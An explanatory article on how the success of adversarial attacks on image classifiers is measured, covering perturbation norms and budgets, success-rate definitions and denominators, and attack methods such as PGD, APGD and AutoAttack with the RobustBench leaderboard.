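# How the success of adversarial attacks on classifiers is measured: success criteria and perturbation budgets

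## What does an adversarial attack do to a classifier?

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labeled correctly, and altered them until AlexNet labeled every one an ostrich. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the average distortion was about 0.0065, which is hard to see.

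Random noise harms a classifier much less than an adversarial perturbation does. When Szegedy and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. An attacker therefore has to search for a perturbation, and some attack methods are better at finding one than others.

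Defenses have improved since 2013, but *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small perturbations as "largely unsolved to this day". On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best ordinary models label 99.5% of the images correctly. The most robust model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images, and 75.28% when an attacker may shift every color value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The 75.28% is an estimate that depends on how good the attacks are. It comes from a standard set of four attacks, and the true figure is lower if they miss some adversarial examples.

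### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of numbers called features. For a grayscale image, these are the brightness values of the pixels (a color image has three values per pixel), and researchers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 1.2 would be brighter than white, so an attack must keep every value within the valid input range, written [0,1], whatever other limits apply. Most digital images store each value in 8 bits, which allows steps of 1/255 after rescaling, so limits are written as multiples of that step, such as 8/255.

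A neural network used as a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. Suppose an image gets logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "ship". The predicted label is "cat", and softmax gives about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. An attacker who closes the gap of 0.5 between "cat" and "dog" has reached the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal and a small change can switch the label. With only two classes, a single score is enough. Its sign gives the label, and the boundary is where the score is zero.

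The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability for the correct class. This loss is about 0.5 for the cat above and would be 2.3 if the probability of "cat" fell to 0.1. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, usually to increase the loss.

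An attacker can raise the loss using the input gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also produces this list with little computation. However, the loss can rise without changing the label. If the probability of "cat" drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss grows almost fivefold, but the label is still "cat".

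### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich". *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. The targeted task is at least as hard, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that one can build an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack toward each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. Perturbation sizes from the two kinds of attack are therefore not directly comparable. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

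Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard definitions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's weights, and can compute input gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be a set of scores or only the predicted label. Gray-box cases lie in between.

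Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it anyway to test the worst case. A classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but the reverse is not true.

### How large is a change?

The perturbation, usually written δ, is the altered input minus the original, so it has one number per feature. To call it small, researchers have to reduce that list to a single number. Most use one of four ℓp norms:

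- ℓ0 is the number of features that changed. (For color images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its color values changed.)
- ℓ1 is the total change, the sum of the absolute values.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

The general formula for d features is ‖δ‖p = (|δ1|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives ℓ1 or ℓ2, and the result approaches ℓ∞ as p grows. ℓ0 is called a norm but isn't one. The perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) has size 2 in ℓ0, 0.07 in ℓ1, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.04 in ℓ∞.

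The size of a perturbation limit is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If an attacker shifts each of them by 8/255, the ℓ∞ size is only 0.031, but the ℓ2 size is 1.74, more than three times the standard ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for these images. The norm also affects how the changes look. Under a tight ℓ0 limit, an attack changes only a few pixels, though possibly conspicuously, while under a tight ℓ∞ limit it makes faint changes across the whole image.

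The change has to be limited because an attacker could otherwise replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the label "dog" would then be right. Rando and colleagues describe the norm as a stand-in for visual similarity, used to make sure that the correct label stays the same. It is a rough stand-in, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits on the narrower ground that a classifier that can't resist perturbations within the limit will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, who need not respect it. A classifier that does resist them may still fail against that attacker.

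### Two aims and two families of attack

An adversarial attack aims to make a classifier err while keeping the perturbation small. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) formulates this as a single problem with two quantities to minimize, subject to the altered input staying within [0,1]. The two aims conflict because a larger perturbation can make the classifier assign a wrong label with high confidence, while a smaller one may only just move the input across the decision boundary, or not move it across at all.

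In practice, an attack either limits the size of the perturbation or minimizes it. A fixed-budget attack searches for the worst error it can cause with a perturbation no larger than a set limit, ε, called the perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

Both families go back to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to attack neural networks as well as simpler models. Vassilev and colleagues trace earlier adversarial examples, against simple spam filters, to 2004. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied a detector of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. They set a maximum distance from the original file and made the score as innocent as they could within it, because a defender can easily stop a file that only just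 crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold a little. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a wrong label and minimized the ℓ2 size of the perturbation that produced it.

### An example small enough to solve by hand

For most neural networks nobody can compute the smallest perturbation exactly at a reasonable cost. For a linear classifier it takes one division. Consider a classifier with two features and the score

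s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5

The classifier labels an input "positive" if its score is zero or more and "negative" if it is below zero. Three inputs, A, B and C, all have the correct label "positive", with scores of 0.35, 0.7 and 1.4. An attacker has to bring the score below zero.

A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, wherever the input lies. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is parallel to the weight vector (3, 4). Each unit of length in that direction changes the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance to the boundary is the score divided by 5. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this closed-form formula for linear classifiers and extends it to other norms.

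In ℓ∞, only the largest change to any feature counts, so the attacker can change both features by the full amount. Lowering each by r reduces the score by 3r + 4r = 7r, so the distance is the score divided by 7. In ℓ1, the changes to all features are added together, so the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the larger weight, and the distance is the score divided by 4.

| Input | Features | Score | Smallest ℓ1 | Smallest ℓ2 | Smallest ℓ∞ |
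|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.35 | 0.0875 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| B | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| C | (0.70, 0.70) | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

Subtracting the ℓ∞ column's values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 from both features of A, B and C respectively gives the point (0.5, 0.5) each time. Its score is 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 − 3.5 = 0. All three ℓ0 distances are 1, because changing the second feature alone is enough to bring the score to 0.

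Moving the input by these distances puts it exactly on the boundary, where the score is zero and the label is still "positive", so the attacker must move it slightly further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do this by making the final perturbation 2% larger. The divisions also assume that the changed features stay within the valid input range. That holds here, but if an input's first feature were already 0, the attacker could not lower it and would have to change the second feature by more.

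Now suppose the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.12. The worst possible perturbation lowers both features by 0.12 and reduces the score by 7 × 0.12 = 0.84. A's score falls from 0.35 to −0.49 and B's from 0.7 to −0.14, so both labels flip. C's score falls from 1.4 to 0.56, so its label stays the same.

No other attack could lower the score of C further. Changing the first feature can reduce the score by at most 3 × 0.12 = 0.36, and changing the second by at most 4 × 0.12 = 0.48, so the score cannot fall below 0.56 within this budget. C therefore has no adversarial example at this budget, though it has one at a budget slightly above 0.2.

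### From two features to thousands

The same arithmetic suggests why imperceptible changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear model with n features and weights of average size m. If every feature moves by ε in the unfavorable direction, the score changes by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of features, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. With the two weights above, a budget of 0.12 shifts the score by 0.84. With 784 features, as in a small image of a digit, and weights of the same average size, the shift is about 329. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

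They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. For a linear two-class model like this one, the most damaging perturbation moves every feature by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of its slope, as it did for A, B and C. For neural networks, this method only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but it is useful because it requires computing the input gradient only once. They named it the fast gradient sign method.

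Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks have adversarial examples because they, too, behave almost linearly around each input. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted the assumption behind this explanation by showing more nonlinearity along the direction of the attack than along random directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus on the cause. They suggest it may be superposition, in which a network packs more concepts into its internal values than it has separate places for.

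For measurement, the fact that a deep network is nonlinear matters more than why it is. A linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere, so a single division is enough to determine whether an input such as C can be flipped. In a deep network the slopes change as the input changes, so an attack has to proceed step by step using local information, and it can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

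## Which results count as a success?

Suppose an attacker runs an attack on 1,000 images. The classifier labels 900 of them correctly before the attack, and the attack makes it mislabel 630 of those 900. A researcher could report a success rate of 70% by counting only the 900 images, or 73% by counting all 1,000 and treating the 100 that were already mislabeled as successes. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outputs counted as successes and which inputs were included in the total.

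### A wrong label or a changed label

A researcher can compare the new label with either the true label or the label that the classifier gave the unaltered input. The two comparisons can disagree only if the classifier was wrong before the attack. For example, if the classifier labeled a picture of a cat "dog" and the attack changes the label to "cat", a researcher who counts changed labels will record a success, although the attack has corrected a mistake.

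Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ here. Often the classifier must get the original input right, but some papers accept any altered input whose label differs from that of the original. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions. Let f be the label from the classifier, c the true label, x the original input and x′ the altered one:

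- Prediction change requires f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Corrupted instance requires f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the new label must differ from the true label of the original.
- Error region requires f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the new label must be wrong for the altered input.

The last two definitions differ only if the perturbation changes the true class, which a small budget should prevent. If the true class stays the same and the classifier labeled the original correctly, all three definitions agree. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore regard them as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers. But *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 models, one of which labeled only 49.0% of unaltered images correctly. For that model, the choice of definition can affect whether an attack counts as a success on about half of the inputs.

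### Which inputs go into the total

Let N be the number of inputs, M the number that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and F the number of those M that the attack flips to a wrong label. In the run above, N is 1,000, M is 900 and F is 630.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | M / N | 90% |
| Success rate over correctly classified inputs | F / M | 70% |
| Success rate over all inputs (error under attack) | (N − M + F) / N | 73% |
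| Accuracy under attack | (M − F) / N | 27% |

The 73% consists of the 630 flipped images and the 100 that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Dividing the 630 flips by all inputs gives 63%, which is the drop in accuracy from 90% to 27%.

The measures are easy to convert into one another. Write A for clean accuracy and S for the success rate over correctly classified inputs. Then

accuracy under attack = (M − F) / N = (M / N) × (1 − F / M) = A × (1 − S)

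Here that is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Error under attack is 1 − A × (1 − S), where A is clean accuracy and S is the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips. S equals 1 minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 model, with a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy under attack of 75.28%, has an error under attack of 24.7%, but the attacks flipped only 19.6% of the images that it first got right.

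If two attacks face the same classifier and the same inputs, both success rates rank them in the same order, because both rise with F. Comparisons between classifiers are less reliable. Suppose a second classifier has a clean accuracy of 60% and the attack flips 60% of the inputs it classifies correctly. The attack's success rate over correctly classified inputs is lower than for the first classifier (60% against 70%), which makes the second look more robust, but its accuracy under attack is also lower (24% against 27%). A classifier can therefore look more robust because it already misclassifies the inputs that would have been easiest to flip.

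Dong and colleagues divide by M for the success rate of untargeted attacks and by N for accuracy under attack. Some authors call F / M the fooling rate, but readers can't infer the denominator from the name alone. They need the definition to interpret a figure such as the 69.1% that Lemeire, Law and colleagues report in *SAIPAS* (2025) for a simulated attack on radar target recognition.

The formulas assume that the 100 misclassified images stay misclassified. An attack that also alters those images may cause the classifier to label a few of them correctly. If that happened to 5 of them, accuracy under attack would rise to 27.5%, while F / M would stay at 70%. Attacking only the correctly classified images avoids this problem.

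Both denominators are reasonable. Leaving out errors that the attack did not cause shows what the attack achieved, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) skips misclassified images for that reason, to keep the problem "non-trivial". Including those errors is more useful to people who have to rely on the classifier, because they care about every error, whatever its cause.

The same question arises for minimum-norm attacks, because an input that the classifier already gets wrong needs a perturbation of size zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, 20% of the inputs need no change when any wrong class counts as a success. Including those zeros makes the average perturbation 20% smaller than the average over the remaining inputs. When Carlini and Wagner tested attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used only images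 that the network classified correctly, because the zeros would have made the attacks look better than they were.

Researchers who run several attacks also have to decide how to combine the results. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as flipped if any of the attacks flips it. Suppose a second attack flips only 600 of the 900 images, but 50 of these are images on which the first attack failed. Together the attacks flip 680 images, for a success rate of 75.6% and an accuracy under attack of 22%. Reporting only the first, stronger attack would give 70% and 27%. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result.

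### What attack libraries compute

Many researchers take these definitions from a software library, sometimes without noticing the choice. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification* computes the untargeted attack success rate as 1 minus the accuracy over all inputs. For the run above it would return 73%, because it counts the 100 inputs the model got wrong before the attack as successes. The library has a separate function for combining several attacks, which counts an input as a success if at least one attack fools the model.

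Foolbox 2.3, an older release, does not run attacks on inputs that the model already misclassifies, according to its *FAQ*. It returns them unaltered as adversarial examples at distance zero, and it gives failed attacks an infinite distance. With a minimum-norm attack, the run above would produce 100 zeros, 630 positive distances and 270 infinities. Their mean is infinite, but their median is finite. Counting the finite distances gives 73% again.

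Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification* measures adversarial accuracy against the true labels, or against the original predictions if the user supplies no true labels. The run's adversarial accuracy is 27% against the true labels. It would be 37% against the original predictions if the 100 misclassified images kept their predicted labels, because those images would then count as correct.

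### Any wrong label or a chosen one

For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide the number of inputs that receive the chosen label by N rather than M. An attack can miss its target and still cause an error, so subtracting this rate from one does not give the accuracy under attack. If a targeted attack succeeds on 40% of inputs, the accuracy under attack could be anything from 0% to 60%.

The success rate also depends heavily on how the target class is chosen. Dong and colleagues drew it at random from all the wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner tried a random wrong class, the wrong class that was easiest to reach and the one that was hardest. Against their CIFAR-10 network, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 99% of images with the easiest target, 51% with a random one and 1% with the hardest. The method almost always failed on the hardest target because no step along its single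 gradient direction led to that class. A tight budget was not the cause, since Carlini and Wagner searched over budgets and accepted a success at any size.

Their own ℓ2 attack had a 100% success rate in every case, but harder targets needed larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was 0.17 for the easiest target, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. On ImageNet, it was 0.32 without a fixed target, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the class that the network considered least likely.

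Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reach a milder conclusion, that choosing a target adds only modestly to the ℓ2 distortion and that the increase shrinks as images get larger. The two results are hard to compare directly. They shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes, which isolates the effect of resolution, whereas ImageNet has both larger images than CIFAR-10 and a hundred times as many classes. A random target among 1,000 classes is more likely to be very different from the original. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also separate the average over all pairs of original and target class from the most difficult pair, and a few targets can be very hard to reach even when the average gap is small.

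An untargeted attack sometimes does worse than a targeted one, even though its task is never harder. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another. Targeting each wrong class in turn can therefore find adversarial examples that a single untargeted run misses. They advise trying both kinds of attack and stating which one produced each result.

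In some applications, only one kind of error matters. An attacker who wants to get malware past a detector needs the detector to label a malicious program "benign" and has no use for the opposite mistake.

### Confidence thresholds and top-5 errors

An attack can change the predicted label by only a small margin. If an attacked picture of a cat gets logits of 2.0 for "dog", 1.9 for "cat" and −1.0 for "ship", softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 0.51 and "cat" 0.46. The classifier is wrong, but a researcher who requires a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label would count the attack as a failure. Version 2.3 of Foolbox lets users choose among several success criteria, including a minimum confidence for a wrong label and a minimum probability for a chosen target.

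Carlini and Wagner build the requirement into the attack itself. Their loss for a target class t is

max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the attack has no incentive to raise the logit of the target class t once it equals the highest logit among the other classes. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the logit of t leads by κ. A lead of κ makes t e^κ times as probable as the runner-up, so a lead of 2.2 gives odds of about nine to one, and a lead of 20 gives odds of about 485 million to one. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main comparison and higher values to produce adversarial examples that would also fool a second network.

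A fixed margin is harder to reach on some networks than on others. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network but 482 for one trained with defensive distillation, a defense that inflates the logits. A margin of 20 is very large for the first network but small for the second. Confidence thresholds have a similar weakness, because a network with inflated logits gives almost every label it predicts a probability close to 1, right or wrong.

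For ImageNet, researchers often report top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest scores. The Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked has a top-5 accuracy of 96%. Under the matching attack criterion, an attack succeeds only if it pushes the true class out of the top five, so swapping the first and second classes is a failure. Any attack that meets this criterion also makes the top prediction wrong, so the top-5 success rate cannot be higher than the ordinary success rate for the same run.

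### When the wrong label is almost right

ImageNet has 130 classes of canines, most of them breeds of dog. An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the classifier mistake one breed for another, a mistake that many people would make on the unaltered photograph. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues measured how common such confusions are.

The researchers started with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly, so that existing errors wouldn't count as successes. The adversarial examples came from their previous study, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), and from two attacks. These were projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps within a budget (here 38/255 in the ℓ∞ norm), and Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 20. They generated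 each example on one network, tried it on the others and kept it if another network gave it any wrong label, which produced 289,244 successes.

In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the network's top five classes for the unaltered image. Only four wrong classes can be in the top five alongside the correct one, so the figure would have been 0.4% if the errors had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes. It was 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

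Of the 53,294 adversarial examples made from pictures of canines, 84.6% were classified as another canine. Part of this is due to the large number of canine classes, since errors spread evenly across all classes would have stayed within the group 13% of the time. But 51.3% of the feline examples also stayed within their group, which has only 13 classes, compared with about 1% for an even spread. The pattern is weaker for human-made objects. Among the 12 classes of mechanisms, the rate was 1.6%, hardly above an even spread.

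These numbers describe adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another under a budget almost five times the usual 8/255. They do not measure the rate for white-box attacks. An untargeted white-box attack may well show the same tendency, because the easiest class to reach is often similar to the correct one, but in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the class.

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these results plausible misclassifications, and ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as a misread road sign that causes an accident. Success rates on ImageNet normally count both equally. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) uses a stricter rule that still does not require a specific target. It sorts the 1,000 labels into 11 broad groups and requires the new label to come from a different group than the original.

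## How is success judged under a fixed perturbation budget?

A fixed-budget attack gives a yes or a no for each input. Either it finds a perturbation within the budget that makes the label wrong, or it fails. The label itself is little help in the search, because it stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary. The attack therefore looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most:

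maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ within [0,1]

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, treat the loss at the altered input as a surrogate for misclassification, but it is an imperfect one. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is right. A loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so another class has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Between those values the prediction can be right or wrong, so the attacker has to check it.

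The same problem appears in adversarial training, a common defense in which developers attack the training images and then adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the method in this form, and most of the networks in this section that resist attacks were trained with variants of it.

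### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method solves the problem in a single step:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The attack uses only the sign of each slope, so with a budget of 8/255, color values with slopes of 0.5 and 0.001 both move by 8/255. The attack then clips any value that has left the valid range.

A single step can be enough to fool an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues trained a network normally on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It labeled 99.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single step with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In a deep network, however, a direction that raises the loss for a small step may not raise it for a full-sized one. Carlini and colleagues warn that the single-step method was never meant as a strong test of robustness and should not be the only attack in an evaluation.

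Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and take a step of size α that raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every feature moves by α in the direction given by the sign of its slope.
3. If the new point lies outside the allowed region, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside.
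4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, an attack that starts from the original image moves a color value of 0.5 by 8/255 in four steps if the slope keeps the same sign. A fifth step would increase the change to 10/255, and the projection reduces it to 8/255. If the slope changes sign, a later step can move the value back, which is impossible with the one-step method. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

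Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a one-step attack and with PGD, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Restarting PGD from other random points also makes the attack stronger. On their robust MNIST network, 40 steps from one starting point left an accuracy of 93.2%, while 100 steps from each of 20 starting points left 89.3%.

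Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, and the group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would find much higher losses. This has held up fairly well for their own networks. Croce and Hein's later attacks reduced the reported accuracy of one of the group's CIFAR-10 networks by only 3 percentage points, to 44.04%. But on some other networks, PGD misses most of the adversarial examples.

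### A version that tunes itself

Croce and Hein traced some of these failures to PGD's fixed step size, which the user has to choose in advance. They also found that the loss often levels off after a few steps, so an attack with many steps isn't necessarily strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a large step size of 2ε and shortens it automatically. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

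At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search therefore explores the whole allowed region early in the run and refines the best result later. The user chooses only the number of steps.

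APGD did better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of the 43 networks tested when all the attacks used the cross-entropy loss. The gain was usually small. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% for APGD and 54.84% for the PGD variant that was most often the best.

The choice of loss can matter far more. If a developer multiplies all of a network's logits by 100, every label stays the same, but the softmax probability of the predicted class moves so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

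DLR = −(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the cat with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, the DLR is −0.5 / 3 ≈ −0.17. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −50 / 300, which is the same value. The DLR is positive only if the classifier's label is wrong. For one CIFAR-10 network in their test, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with the cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with a targeted form of the DLR.

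### Why the perturbations fill the budget

These attacks usually keep going after they cross the decision boundary. In the earlier linear example, inputs A and B need ℓ∞ perturbations of just over 0.05 and 0.1 to change their labels. With a budget of 0.12, the fast gradient sign method moves both by 0.12, because the loss is still rising after the label has flipped. Similarly, on neural networks, PGD and APGD continue until the projection stops them, as long as the loss keeps rising in some direction.

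When an attack uses nearly all of its budget ε, its average perturbation size is close to ε and mostly reflects the limit the researcher set. A strong attack and a weak one can both average 8/255 even if one flips twice as many labels. Some implementations stop at the first wrong label and produce smaller perturbations, but their sizes depend on the path and the step size and are not necessarily near the minimum. To learn how small a perturbation would be enough, a researcher can rerun the attack at other budgets. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over budgets for each input.

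The useful comparison between two fixed-budget attacks is thus their success rate on the same network, the same inputs and the same budget.

### AutoAttack and the worst case for each input

No single attack is the best on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
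- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class, also with nine targets. It succeeds if the result fits within the budget.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, observes the scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per input.

The first three of AutoAttack's four attacks use 100 steps per target or run. All settings are fixed, so researchers who test different defenses use the same procedure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack on its own models, lists the same four attacks, and calls the ensemble a popular benchmark.

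AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds on it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. To save time, it runs each attack only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break.

Two CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's test show how much the combination can matter. The budget is 8/255 for the first and a nearly identical 0.031 for the second.

| Accuracy under attack | Network of Carmon et al. | Network of Xiao et al. |
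|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.69% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 61.74% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 59.54% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 60.12% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 20.44% |
| Any of the four | 59.53% | 18.50% |

On the first network, the targeted APGD attack alone is almost as effective as all four attacks combined. On the second, FAB breaks no images and Square Attack does best, but the other attacks break 194 images that Square Attack misses, out of 10,000 test images. The second network would have appeared more robust than the first in an evaluation that used only FAB.

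In 2020 tests on 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. These results explain why AutoAttack became the standard. The accuracy it measures is still only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reran Square Attack on the Xiao network with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

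### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models at a fixed budget and ranks them by the accuracy that remains. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure as the best known robust accuracy. AutoAttack raises a warning if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because it should rarely succeed where they failed.

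The organizers exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when they classify an input, and models that solve an optimization problem for each prediction. Such designs often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness, but excluding them also keeps any truly robust model of these kinds out of the ranking.

In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had raised the record to 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 75.28%, so progress has continued but slowed. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) still describe RobustBench as a common benchmark but object to its use of a single budget, because the ranking can change at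 a different one.

### Where the usual budgets come from

Researchers justified the earliest budgets by arguing that a classifier should tolerate changes of that size. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to perturbations below that size. For MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink, they thought a classifier should cope with much larger perturbations, up to 0.25 in each direction. People can still read the digits at that level.

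Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the allowed perturbations to capture visual similarity but didn't explain why they chose these values. Croce and Hein tested at the same budgets and added an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, also without explaining the values. The RobustBench paper says its thresholds come from the literature and are small enough to leave the true label unchanged.

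Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, wrote that they knew of no published reasons for the customary budgets. That seems slightly too strong, since Goodfellow and colleagues did offer arguments for particular budgets. But their arguments lead to 1/255 and 0.25, and the field settled on other values. The standard budgets are best understood as conventions that researchers keep using largely because earlier work used them.

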